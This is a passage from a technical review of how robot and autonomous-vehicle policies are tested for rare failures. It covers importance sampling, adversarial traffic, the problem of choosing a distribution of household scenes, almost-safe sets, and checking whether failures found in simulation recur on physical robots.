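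The table shows the average size of the error in the estimated failure rate over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts each. The true rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so random testing would find one to three failures per trial on average.

| System under test | Steps | Random testing | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
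| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

A poorly learned proposal can give a worse estimate than random testing. The method of Corso and colleagues had larger errors than random testing on both aircraft problems, as did the cross-entropy method on the F-16.

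### Adversarial traffic

Importance sampling became well known in robotics through tests of automated cars. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated highway traffic in which the surrounding vehicles mostly behaved like recorded human drivers. Once a second, a program scored every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle. The score was the probability that a human driver would make the manoeuvre, multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. To estimate the chance of a crash, the program used a simple driving model in place of that car.

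When a nearby vehicle could cause a crash, the program used a defensive mixture to change the manoeuvre probabilities of only the most dangerous vehicle, and the others drove normally. This altered just 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres around the car. An unaltered manoeuvre has a weight of 1, so few of the weights multiplied together could make the product vary.

Each test covered 400 metres of driving. The table shows how many tests it took to narrow the 90% confidence interval to ±30% of the estimated crash rate.

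| Car under test | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre. They removed uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, from the training data because the network could learn nothing from them. In highway simulations, the method needed about 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic.

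They also drove a real car on two physical test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. They reached the same 30% threshold after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. The network had to learn from traffic whose behaviour stayed fixed. When it learned from traffic that it was changing itself, it caused more and more crashes in training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

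### Repeating the same test

In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) applied the 2021 test 100 times to the same simulated car and got 100 different risk estimates. The number of runs per test also varied widely, reaching nearly 90,000. For two other cars, which generally drove worse, the maximum was about 4,000. Nobody could have predicted these differences before testing.

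Capito and colleagues blame the stopping rule. Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021) point out that testers don't know in advance how many samples they need for a given precision, so they usually stop once the error bar is small enough. But the error bar is calculated from the same runs as the estimate. With the 30% threshold used in the driving studies, the cup test would stop after about 90 rollouts, which would have less than a 1% chance of including a wet cup.

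Their repair sets the number of runs in advance. It builds on work by Chatterjee and Diaconis, who showed that the number needed grows roughly as e^D, where D measures how far the proposal is from the nominal distribution. The test then divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, starting from a random point that all testers share, and rounds the estimate to the midpoint of its interval.

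Capito and colleagues tested this method on three controllers for a simulated pendulum, with 145,800 runs per test. For each controller, all 100 repeats gave the same result, while results from the usual stopping rule varied. The intervals were about 14 percentage points wide, so a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs and one that fails once in a million would almost always get the same result. Narrower intervals would need more runs.

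Capito and colleagues also compared two controllers for a simulated two-legged robot under repeated pushes, testing each 35 times. With the usual stopping rule, the riskier controller appeared safer in 35 of the 1,225 possible pairs of tests. With 10,939 runs per test and rounding, every repeat agreed. They could not apply the repair to the driving test because its nominal distribution was not public. They had to assume one for the two-legged robot because no standard specifies how often such a robot meets each kind of push.

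## The missing distribution of household and factory scenes

Every estimate of a failure rate assumes a nominal distribution of scenarios, and nobody has one for household robots. A sceptic could argue that a failure rate for a household robot therefore has no agreed meaning, however many rollouts it is based on. The argument has three premises: a failure probability is defined only relative to a distribution of scenarios, driving researchers can estimate their distribution from recorded traffic, and no comparable record exists of the objects, clutter, lighting and requests in homes.

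### One policy, several failure rates

Software engineers call the nominal distribution the operational profile, a term that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits to Musa (1993). The profile matters because two people who run the same program can face different failure rates if they use it differently, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The earlier point that a count of failures is not a failure rate also holds for ordinary software. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, so removing 100 of them would prevent one failure in 50 years.

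Suppose a robot policy fails on 20% of transparent cups and 0.1% of all other objects. If t is the share of objects that are transparent cups, the overall failure rate is 0.2t + 0.001(1 − t).

| Share of transparent objects | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 21 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 |

More rollouts would make the 20% and 0.1% failure rates more precise, but they would not measure t, the share of objects the robot handles that are transparent. For a buyer who accepts a failure rate of 1%, the robot is reliable enough only if t is below about 4.5%.

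Which of two policies is better can also depend on the distribution. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus et al., 2026) tested several policies in cluttered simulated rooms. DreamZero picked up a partly hidden object in 18.0% of trials, against 14.1% for π0.5, but packed objects into a container in only 7.0%, against 12.1% for π0.5. For an owner who asks only for these two tasks, DreamZero is therefore the better choice only if packing makes up less than about 43% of requests.

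The distribution of household and factory scenes matters unless a policy fails equally often in all conditions, and current VLAs are far from that.

### How good the driving data are

Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but even a large driving record can misrepresent dangerous moments. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's public dataset with robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix. The dataset contained too few short gaps between vehicles and too few abrupt decelerations. One likely cause is the software that produced the dataset, which smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames. The recordings also come from different years and cities, which could explain part of the difference. A simulator built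 on the dataset alone would probably make traffic look too safe.

Crashes are rarer still, so traffic models learned from ordinary driving tend to get their frequency wrong. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding human error. Each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probability of each kind of error and rerun the simulation until the mix of crash types matches real crash statistics, so the method requires an independent count of real crashes.

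Even a good count describes only the people and places it came from. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them at Waymo, asked how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated

adjusted crash rate = Σ (Waymo's miles in cell s × human crash rate in cell s) / Σ (Waymo's miles in cell s)

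In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. Another Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), also matched the hours of driving. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. This required a new source of traffic data because mileage by hour had been hard to obtain.

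The driving distribution is therefore wrong in places, and the choice of population alone can shift a rate by 70%. But researchers could measure these errors because people count both miles and crashes. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form, namely that driving has a distribution people can check and correct.

### What records of homes exist

Several projects have recorded homes, but none was designed to measure how often each scene occurs. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) contains 10,124 hours of video that contributors filmed in their own workplaces and homes. It was designed to capture skilled manual work, such as plumbing and engine repair, so it over-represents tradespeople who are willing to film themselves working. The people who recorded household tasks for *RDT2* (2026) handled more than 1,000 different objects, but the researchers had encouraged them to vary their choices. That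 variety is useful for training a policy, but it hides how often people normally use each object, which we need to know to estimate a failure rate.

The most direct household test so far has the same limitation. Figure, an American humanoid maker, ran its Helix 2.5 policy in 30 Bay Area homes that the robot had never entered and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). This is strong evidence that the policy can work in unfamiliar rooms, but weaker evidence of how often it would fail an owner, because Figure chose the tasks. The company also rented the homes, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026), and rented homes may hold fewer personal belongings than lived-in ones.

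The main obstacle is now collecting representative data rather than labelling it. Guru and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, count the objects close to the target in 396 episodes from the DROID collection, and only 17% had four or more. The count matters because every policy they tested succeeded less than half as often in scenes with at least five nearby distractors as in scenes with none. The same method would work on photographs of kitchens, but the field lacks a representative sample of homes whose owners agree to the photographs.

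Such a sample would still leave two problems. First, driving failures can be counted per mile, but household failures could be counted per grasp, per request or per day, and a robot that fails in 1% of grasps will fail in about 10% of tasks that need ten of them. Second, the average failure rate may be far from the rate in most homes. Suppose 1% of all objects are transparent, but they are all in one home in 50, where they make up half the objects. If the robot fails 10% of the time in those homes and 0.1% of the time in the rest, its average failure rate is about 0.3%.

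The third premise is therefore true today, though a survey could weaken it. The conclusion needs a small correction, because a household failure rate is meaningful once the tester states the distribution. There is no agreement on which distribution to use, but a standards body could choose one. The resulting failure rate would allow fair comparisons between robots, but it would not predict how a robot performs in a particular kitchen.

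### How far factories differ

The distribution of scenes is much easier to measure in a fixed factory cell, because the manufacturer has a list of parts, the lamps and cameras stay in place, and a computer can log every pick. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day meets a condition that affects one pick in 1,000 about once a day, so 100 days of logs give its frequency to within about 10%. A one-in-a-million condition appears on average once in nearly three years. Missing it changes the estimated failure rate by at most one failure per million picks, but it matters a great deal if that failure crushes someone's hand.

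The logs also cover only one cell at one time. A new supplier, a shinier coating or a different product changes the distribution, and a neighbouring factory has its own. A warehouse that handles whatever customers order has some of a home's variety but, unlike a home, records what passes through it. The sceptic's argument is therefore strong for homes, weaker for warehouses, and mostly wrong for a cell that handles the same few parts all year, except when it concerns rare injuries.

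### Substitutes and their biases

The usual substitute is to give each parameter a range and sample it evenly. *RoboPRO* (2026), for example, draws the clutter density of its cluttered training scenes evenly from 6 to 15. Common and rare cases then count equally, as they do in FATE-VLA's random scenes. The result also depends on the scale used for sampling. In the failure-boundary search described earlier, Kim set object masses from 0.05 to 2 kg on a logarithmic scale. Sampling evenly on that scale puts half the objects below 0.32 kg, while sampling evenly in kilograms would put half of them below 1.03 kg. Heavy objects were harder to hold, so sampling evenly in kilograms would give a higher failure rate for the same robot.

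Generated interiors look more like homes, but the generator's rules determine how often each kind of scene appears. Guru and colleagues created clutter by moving graspable objects in the room to within a set radius of the target, then kept only the scenes in which a planner with full knowledge of the simulation completed the task. Crowding the target makes the test harder than an ordinary room, while removing the scenes where the planner failed makes it easier, and nobody knows which bias is larger. These biases do little harm when comparing policies, since all of them face the same scenes.

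Scanned homes have real layouts. *LIVIN* (2026) reconstructs lived-in homes and finds an average of 9.0 objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers, in each living room and 7.7 in each kitchen. But a scan captures one moment, perhaps just after the owner has tidied up, and only in homes whose owners allowed it. It also misses what a camera cannot see. SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues' system for turning a video into a simulated scene, uses a vision-language model to assign each object's mass and friction, so a full milk carton may weigh as much as an empty one. If the reconstruction also loses glassware more often than other objects, the simulated home will have too few transparent cups, and the estimated failure rate will be too low.

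Benchmarks usually give every task equal weight. If an owner wants the dishwasher emptied every day and a bed made once a week, weighting by frequency would count the first task seven times as heavily. Designers also choose tasks for reasons such as exposing a weakness or staying within what a simulator can model, and neither has much to do with how often people want the task done.

Deployment logs are the only substitute that records real use, but they are available only after release. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know a program's exact operational profile before its release, although similar products can give a rough estimate. For robots, what the logs contain also depends on the policy. An owner whose robot has broken two glasses will stop asking it to carry them, so glasses disappear from the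 log and the measured failure rate falls even though the robot has not improved. When the next version handles glass well, owners will start asking again, and the old log will underestimate how often the robot handles glass.

### Rates by condition and bounds

A tester can avoid choosing a distribution by reporting a separate failure rate for each condition. The buyer then supplies the weights, just as Chen and colleagues reweighted crash rates by Waymo's mileage. *OA-WAM* (2026) reports results in this form for a physical arm, with 20 trials for each policy in each of eight changed conditions. One rival policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with a different tablecloth but only 9 of 20 with a lookalike cup nearby, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

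Small samples limit what such a table can show. The policy introduced in *OA-WAM* succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on one task, which is compatible with a true success rate from 76% to 99%. Even 20 successes out of 20 would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The number of conditions also multiplies when factors interact, and ten factors with three settings each make 59,049 combinations. Each condition is itself a small distribution. For example, "transparent cup" covers tumblers and wine glasses, in sunlight and in shade.

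The tester can also report a range of failure rates for a range of distributions. If the tester is confident only that between 1% and 10% of objects are transparent, the failure rate can only be narrowed to between 0.3% and 2.1%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a formal version of this idea, the imprecise Dirichlet model, to assess groups of language-model agents. The model considers every prior belief about usage with a given total weight s, rather than a single prior. After M logged requests, of which m were of a certain type, the expected share of that type lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s).

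With 3 transparent objects in 100 requests and s = 2, the model puts the share of requests involving transparent objects between 2.9% and 4.9%, and the policy's failure rate between 0.7% and 1.1%. With no log, the share can be anything from 0 to 1. The narrow range after 100 requests reflects only the choice of prior. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 100 runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, which gives failure rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. Both calculations assume that future requests will resemble the logged ones.

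A tester can also start from one distribution and allow for a stated amount of change. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows how to adjust performance bounds so that they hold with the same confidence after such a shift. In the simplest bound of this kind, moving a share d of the probability from some scenarios to others changes the failure rate by at most d. Going from 1% to 10% transparent objects moves 9 percentage points of probability, so the bound allows the failure rate to rise by up to 9 points, but it actually rises by 1.8. For a robot that should fail once in 1,000 picks, even a one-point shift makes the bound too loose to be useful.

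The wider the family of distributions, the worse the bound becomes. If the tester allows every possible distribution, the highest failure rate is the one in the worst single scene, and the problem becomes falsification again.

A developer could instead monitor whether an assumed distribution still fits during deployment. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) compares a robot's average cost in deployment with a bound on its cost in the training distribution. The comparison has a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) for n deployments and an error probability δ. By this formula, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.3% to 2.1% with δ = 0.05 would take at least 4,600 deployments. The formula works for any bounded cost, but a test designed for counts of rare failures would need only a few hundred deployments. Both tests give a warning only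 after the extra failures have happened.

### Almost-safe sets

In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) object to reducing a legged robot's safety to a single rate, partly because the rate does not show under what conditions the robot is safe. They look instead for a set of states in which the robot almost never fails. A state might be the robot's current speed together with the speed it has just been told to reach.

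The tester covers a candidate set Φ with small boxes, whose size is fixed by a resolution δ, and starts runs from the centres of the boxes. Φ is "εδ-almost safe" if a run that starts from a randomly drawn centre has a probability of at most ε of ending in failure. To establish this with confidence 1 − β, the tester needs N consecutive runs that neither fail nor leave the covered set, where

N ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − ε)

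For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, N is 2,995. The rule that testers use for random rollouts, "three divided by the failure rate", approximates this calculation.

When the safe set isn't known in advance, an algorithm finds it by trimming a generous candidate set. It runs the robot from random boxes. After a failure, it removes the boxes that led there and tests nearby states next. If a safe run reaches a state outside the set, the algorithm adds that state. It stops after N consecutive safe runs that leave the set unchanged.

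Weng and colleagues applied this in simulation to six robot-controller pairs. The robots were Rabbit, a two-legged machine that moves only in a vertical plane; Cassie, the robot from the earlier push tests; and Digit, a humanoid.

| Test | What varied | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speed | Current and commanded speed | Rabbit can speed up to 1.5 m/s but falls easily if told to slow abruptly from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s |
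| Repeated changes of speed | Speed, frequency of the changes, and whether the robot is speeding up, steady or slowing down | One Cassie controller copes with slow and fast switching but falls at frequencies in between |
| Slopes | Current speed, commanded speed and slope | One Digit controller is safe everywhere the other is, and in further states too |
| Pushes | Speed and the force of pushes along and across the direction of walking | One Cassie controller resists pushes from the left better at 0.2 m/s and from the right better at 0.4 m/s |

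These results are more useful to a buyer than a fall rate. In the speed test, one Cassie controller and one Digit controller had safe sets of similar size, but one was better at speeding up abruptly and the other at slowing down abruptly. The testing effort was modest. Across the first three tests, one Digit controller needed an average of 619 runs of at most ten seconds each, including the 342 final clean runs required for ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001.

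The method still depends partly on a nominal distribution. The algorithm draws starting boxes evenly unless the tester chooses otherwise, so ε measures a share of boxes, not of real use. A robot could pass with ε = 0.001 and still spend half its working life in the 0.1% of boxes where it falls. Anything the tester leaves out of the state, such as floor friction, must also follow a fixed distribution during the tests. But the tester states the region openly, so a buyer can check whether it covers the intended use.

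### Why this fails for cluttered scenes

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, while the number of clean runs does not depend on how many variables there are. With ten intervals per variable, the two speeds in the first test make 100 boxes. Five objects on a table, each with two coordinates and an angle, make 10¹⁵, and varying the lighting or the kinds of object would add more.

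In principle, 2,995 runs without a failure would still certify such a set. But the robot might fail in up to 0.1% of the boxes, or a trillion of them, and these could include the arrangements people make most often, such as cups standing close together.

Getting those clean runs is harder. A policy that fails from 0.3% of the boxes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure, so the algorithm must first cut out nearly all the failing boxes. If the failures share a variable that the tester included, such as transparency, the tester can exclude every transparent cup at once. But the algorithm will never finish removing the failing boxes a few at a time if they are scattered among trillions of layouts.

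The boxes also rely on similar states behaving alike. There is an obvious way to measure the distance between two walking speeds, but not between a mug and a wine glass. Moving a cup by even a centimetre may put its handle out of reach. A manipulation task also changes the scene, so the set has to cover every arrangement the robot creates along the way.

Almost-safe sets are therefore practical only for narrowly defined household tasks. A tester could fix the room and the lighting, choose one type of cup, and vary its two position coordinates and its angle, which makes 1,000 boxes. This would map where on the table the robot can be trusted with that cup, but an owner would still have to know how often the cup stands in those places.

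## Whether failures found in simulation occur on physical robots

Almost-safe sets, like most of the failures described so far, come from simulation. Before acting on them, a developer needs to know whether a physical robot would fail too. Researchers who report that a simulator agrees with reality can mean any of four things. The simulator may rank policies correctly. It may predict how often each policy completes its task. It may predict how often a policy fails in a particular way, such as toppling a glass, which a success rate does not reveal. Or it may reproduce individual failures, so that a scene that makes the policy fail in simulation also makes it fail on a physical robot. Scenario search depends on simulators reproducing individual failures, but much of the published evidence is about whether they rank policies correctly.

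### Success rates and violation rates

*MANIGUARD* compares task success and safety in simulation and on a physical Franka arm. Three fine-tuned policies (π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6) each attempted two tasks in both settings. In Clutter, the robot had to retrieve an object from dense tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In Cabinet, it had to open a drawer and leave its path clear without knocking anything over. Each policy had 30 rollouts per task under standard conditions and 30 more with a recoloured target or moved objects, which gives twelve matched comparisons between simulation and the physical arm. The table sums the results across the three policies.

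| Task and conditions | Successes, simulated | Successes, physical | Violations, simulated | Violations, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, standard | 57 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 41 of 90 | 49 of 90 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, standard | 23 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 10 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 19 | 37 |
| All | 131 of 360 | 134 of 360 | 46 | 123 |

Simulation predicted an overall success rate of 36%, and the physical rate was 37%, although individual cells differed by up to 30 percentage points. Simulation also ranked the three policies correctly by safe success, meaning success without a violation, in all four rows. Across the twelve cells, simulated and physical rates had a correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but 0.09 for violations.

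Clutter rules explain part of this, since the simulated robots never broke one in 180 rollouts, while the physical robots did so 57 times. A search for Clutter violations in this simulator would probably have found none, and a developer could have wrongly concluded that the physical robots would not commit them either.

In Cabinet, the simulator produced violations, but they did not predict which policies would have the most on the physical arm. Under changed conditions, π0.5 had the fewest simulated violations (4 of 30) and GR00T the most (9). On the physical arm the order was reversed, with 19 for π0.5 and 4 for GR00T. Over the six Cabinet cells alone, the correlation between simulated and physical results is 0.02.

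Some of the disagreement may come from how the simulated and physical rollouts were compared. A program checked the simulated rollouts against the rules, while an operator judged the physical ones by eye. Each task had only one physical scene, which matched the simulated ones only approximately. With only twelve cells, a correlation of 0.09 is also compatible with a true value as high as about 0.6, although chance cannot explain the difference between 0 and 57.

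The same kinds of unsafe behaviour occurred in simulation and on the physical robot. In both, GR00T sometimes knocked over an object in front of the drawer before opening it. A developer could have found this weakness in simulation, but could not have learned there how often to expect it on the robot.

### The same layouts on a real table

Matched cells compare rates, so they cannot show whether the same scene causes a failure both in simulation and on the physical robot. Testing that requires pairing individual rollouts. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on 45 tabletop layouts, once in simulation and once on a physical SO-101 arm. Hickok rebuilt each layout by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view and placing the real objects to match. None of the policies had been trained on data from the physical setup. Four were learned policies.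 The fifth was an agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to plan the task and Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four policies, to grasp objects.

Simulation ranked all five in the right order but overestimated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Outcomes matched in 158 of the 225 pairs of rollouts. Of the other 67 pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the physical robot. Each layout had only one run in each setting, so some disagreement is inevitable, but chance alone would produce about as many disagreements in each direction.

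Hickok traced much of the gap to physical differences between the simulated and real setups. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place, which counts as a failure. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

A tester searching these layouts for failures would have started with the 99 that occurred in simulation. A physical failure also occurred in 89 of these cases, an apparent confirmation rate of 90%.

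| Policy | Failed in simulation | Failed physically | Failed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 15 | 21 | 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 | 34 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 23 | 37 | 22 |
| MolmoAct2 | 34 | 38 | 34 |
| All | 99 | 146 | 89 |

That 90% is misleading because the policies failed so often on the physical table anyway. MolmoAct2 failed in 38 of its 45 physical layouts, so 34 layouts picked at random would include about 29 failures. The same calculation for all five policies gives about 72 confirmations out of 99, even if the simulator's predictions were unrelated to which layouts were hard. The other 17 or so confirmations are the evidence that the simulator identified hard layouts better than chance.

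A failure that occurs both in simulation and on a physical robot may also have a different cause in each. In a separate comparison, Hickok trained one GR00T N1.6 policy on physical demonstrations and another on simulated ones, and tested each in its own setting on 906 matched episodes. The overall mix of failures was fairly similar. On tasks that required placing or moving an object relative to others, imprecise placement caused 55% of physical failures and 41% of simulated ones, with the rest split between bad grasps and choosing the wrong object. But in the 144 episodes where both policies failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time, not far above chance. The policies had different training data and the objects stood in different positions, so this result probably understates how well a good simulator can reproduce physical failures when the policy and layout are the same.

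A simulator that produces a correct ranking in one study may not do so in the next. Hickok cites a re-test of SIMPLER, a simulator designed to predict results on physical robots, in which the simulated and physical rankings agreed only weakly.

### When the simulator is harsher than reality

A policy can also fail in simulation but succeed on the physical robot. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated copies of eight physical tasks for a two-armed robot. The company trained one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on physical demonstrations only and tested it in both settings. Simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.96 across five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, and 0.74 across all eight, which included three precision tasks. These correlations compare tasks, not policies, so they show whether the tasks that are harder in simulation are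 also harder on the physical robot.

In one precision task, the robot had to put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded in 70% of physical trials and in none of the simulated ones. The simulated robot kept trying, but a bad placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not handle them folded. On an easier task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the success rate alone would hide most of the gap. The policy succeeded in 100% of physical trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the simulated robot needed about ten attempts to pick up the spoon, while the physical robot needed one.

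A search that rewards failure would soon produce mostly scenarios with the glasses, and a developer might spend weeks working on a problem that is far less common on the physical robot.

Hickok's policies were trained in simulation and did better there, while X Square Robot's policy was trained on physical data and did better on the physical robot. Two studies cannot establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a policy performs best on the images and contacts it was trained on. If the pattern holds, simulated searches will produce more false alarms for policies trained on physical data and miss more failures for policies trained in simulation.

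### What a simulated score leaves out

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten policies on 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. π0.5 came first in both settings, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on the physical robots, and X-VLA fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two sets of average scores is about 0.58. The physical tasks were not copies of the simulated ones and used three different robots, so the tasks may explain as much of the difference in rankings as the simulator does.

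The physical trials also revealed behaviour that the scores did not reflect. Several policies jittered or oscillated, repeated actions that had no effect, or pressed unsteadily against objects. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or intervene. It had already scored close to zero in simulation, but a robot that stands still can also score that low. A tester could detect much of this behaviour in simulation by measuring how abruptly the commands change, although delays in real motors and cameras can add instability that the simulator lacks.

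### Object shapes found by search

Unlike these comparisons, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a search for failures. It looked for object shapes that make a policy fail, then tried such shapes on a physical arm.

The method starts with an ordinary object, such as a bottle, represented as a mesh of small triangles. It picks a few points on the surface as handles, which it will move, and others as anchors, which stay where they are. Pulling a single point out of a mesh would leave a spike, so the method gives every triangle a matrix that describes how it should stretch or turn. It then solves for the positions of all the mesh points that minimise

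mismatch with the triangles' matrices + λ × movement of the anchors

where both terms are squared distances and λ sets how firmly the anchors hold. If the handles have not reached their targets, the method adjusts the matrices and solves again. The result is a smooth change, such as a bottle with a slightly bent neck.

A vision-language model chooses the handles from four views of the object marked with numbered points. It proposes sets of points to move, then ranks the sets by how plausible the new shapes would look and how likely they are to make the robot fail. It did poorly on industrial parts such as USB connectors, for which a person can choose the handles instead.

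The optimiser keeps a population of deformed shapes. In each round, it moves a random subset of each shape's handles by a small random amount and runs the policy on every new shape from many starting poses. It then copies the shapes with the lowest success rates into the next round. Moving only some of the handles preserves the parts of a shape that already cause failures. The tester can also limit the handles' average movement so that the search finds only small changes.

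Goel and colleagues applied the search to a grasping policy with 22 household objects, policies for inserting industrial parts, and a policy for opening drawers. In all three areas, it found shapes that made the policy fail catastrophically, which they define as a drop of more than 50% in performance. They then tested grasping and insertion on the physical arm, where success fell from 90% to as low as 22.5% on these shapes. The robot gripped a deformed screwdriver badly and let a deformed bottle slip, and a deformed USB plug twisted in the gripper when it touched the socket.

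This is stronger evidence than a correlation because each deformed object can be compared with the original. The arm, policy and task stayed the same, so the shape is the most likely cause of the extra failures. Shape is also easier to reproduce than friction or lighting, and the insertion policy used measured positions, so differences between real and simulated images mattered less. But 22.5% was the lowest result, and a developer also needs to know how many of the shapes found in simulation cause no problems on the physical robot. The quadruped trials described earlier also show that failures found by search can recur on a physical robot.

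### Predictions from edited photographs

A tester can also predict physical failures without simulating any physics. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a generative model to edit camera images recorded under normal conditions, for example by changing the lighting or adding distracting objects. An anomaly detector built for the policy then measured how far the edited images departed from those the policy could handle, and the method converted this measurement into a predicted success rate.

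In more than 500 hardware trials across twelve changed conditions, the predicted and measured success rates differed by less than 0.19 on average. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a condition with 80% success from one with 20%, but not from one with 70%. Guessing 50% every time would give an average error of 0.25 if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method is therefore best used to decide which conditions to try first on the robot.

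Edited photographs involve no simulated physics, so they avoid its errors but cannot show physical effects such as a wet cup slipping. They can show the policy changes in appearance, such as a red tablecloth. Because they come from normal rollouts, they also do not show where the robot would end up after a first small mistake.

### Why searches find simulator errors

All simulators have errors. In random testing, errors that make scenes too easy can partly cancel errors that make them too hard. A search prevents this because it keeps the scenes with the most simulated failures. Those failures can come from a real weakness in the policy or from a simulator error, and the scenes that look hardest usually have some of both.

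Suppose a policy's physical failure rate averages 20% and varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Suppose the simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve. If a search returns a scene with a simulated failure rate of 60%, the best estimate of the physical rate is

20% + 10²/(10² + 10²) × (60% − 20%) = 40%

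Half of the apparent excess is simulator error. If the error had twice the standard deviation, the estimate would be 28%. More searching finds more extreme simulated rates, which have larger expected errors in absolute terms.

Real simulator errors are often less evenly spread than in this example, and they tend to be largest where contact is complicated, as when a thin edge presses on another object or several objects touch at once. Developers also tend to tune a simulator on ordinary scenes, so nobody may have checked its behaviour at the extremes that an optimiser explores. A faulty failure oracle causes the same problem, and a tester may face both in one scene.

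### Confirming a failure

The tester first checks a failure in simulation, before using a physical robot. The tester reruns the scene with new random seeds, then with a shorter simulation time step, and then with mass and friction shifted by the largest plausible measurement error. If a failure disappears when friction changes by 5%, nobody could reproduce it reliably on a physical robot, and the tester can set it aside. A failure that depends on the time step is probably an error in the simulator.

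The next step is to rebuild the scene physically. Hickok's overhead projection works well for positioning objects, and Hickok compared the camera view with a reference image before each run to catch drift in the camera or lighting. These methods still miss some errors, as the bin shows. A tester should also weigh and measure the objects, because an error in mass does not appear in a photograph.

The tester then alternates repeats of the rollout with a matched control, the same scene with only the suspect factor returned to normal. If the suspected cause is a tilted camera, the control has a straight camera and the same objects in the same places. Alternating the two prevents a warming motor or fading daylight from affecting only one of them.

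| Found scene | Matched control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails often | Fails rarely | The failure is real, and the changed factor causes it |
| Fails often | Fails often | The policy is weak here, but for another reason |
| Fails rarely | Fails rarely | The simulator is wrong, or the rebuilt scene differs from the simulated one |

Ten runs each of the found scene and the control are enough to detect a large effect. If the found scene fails eight times and the control once, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. Four failures against one would be unconvincing, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 40%, the tester needs about 32 runs of each scene.

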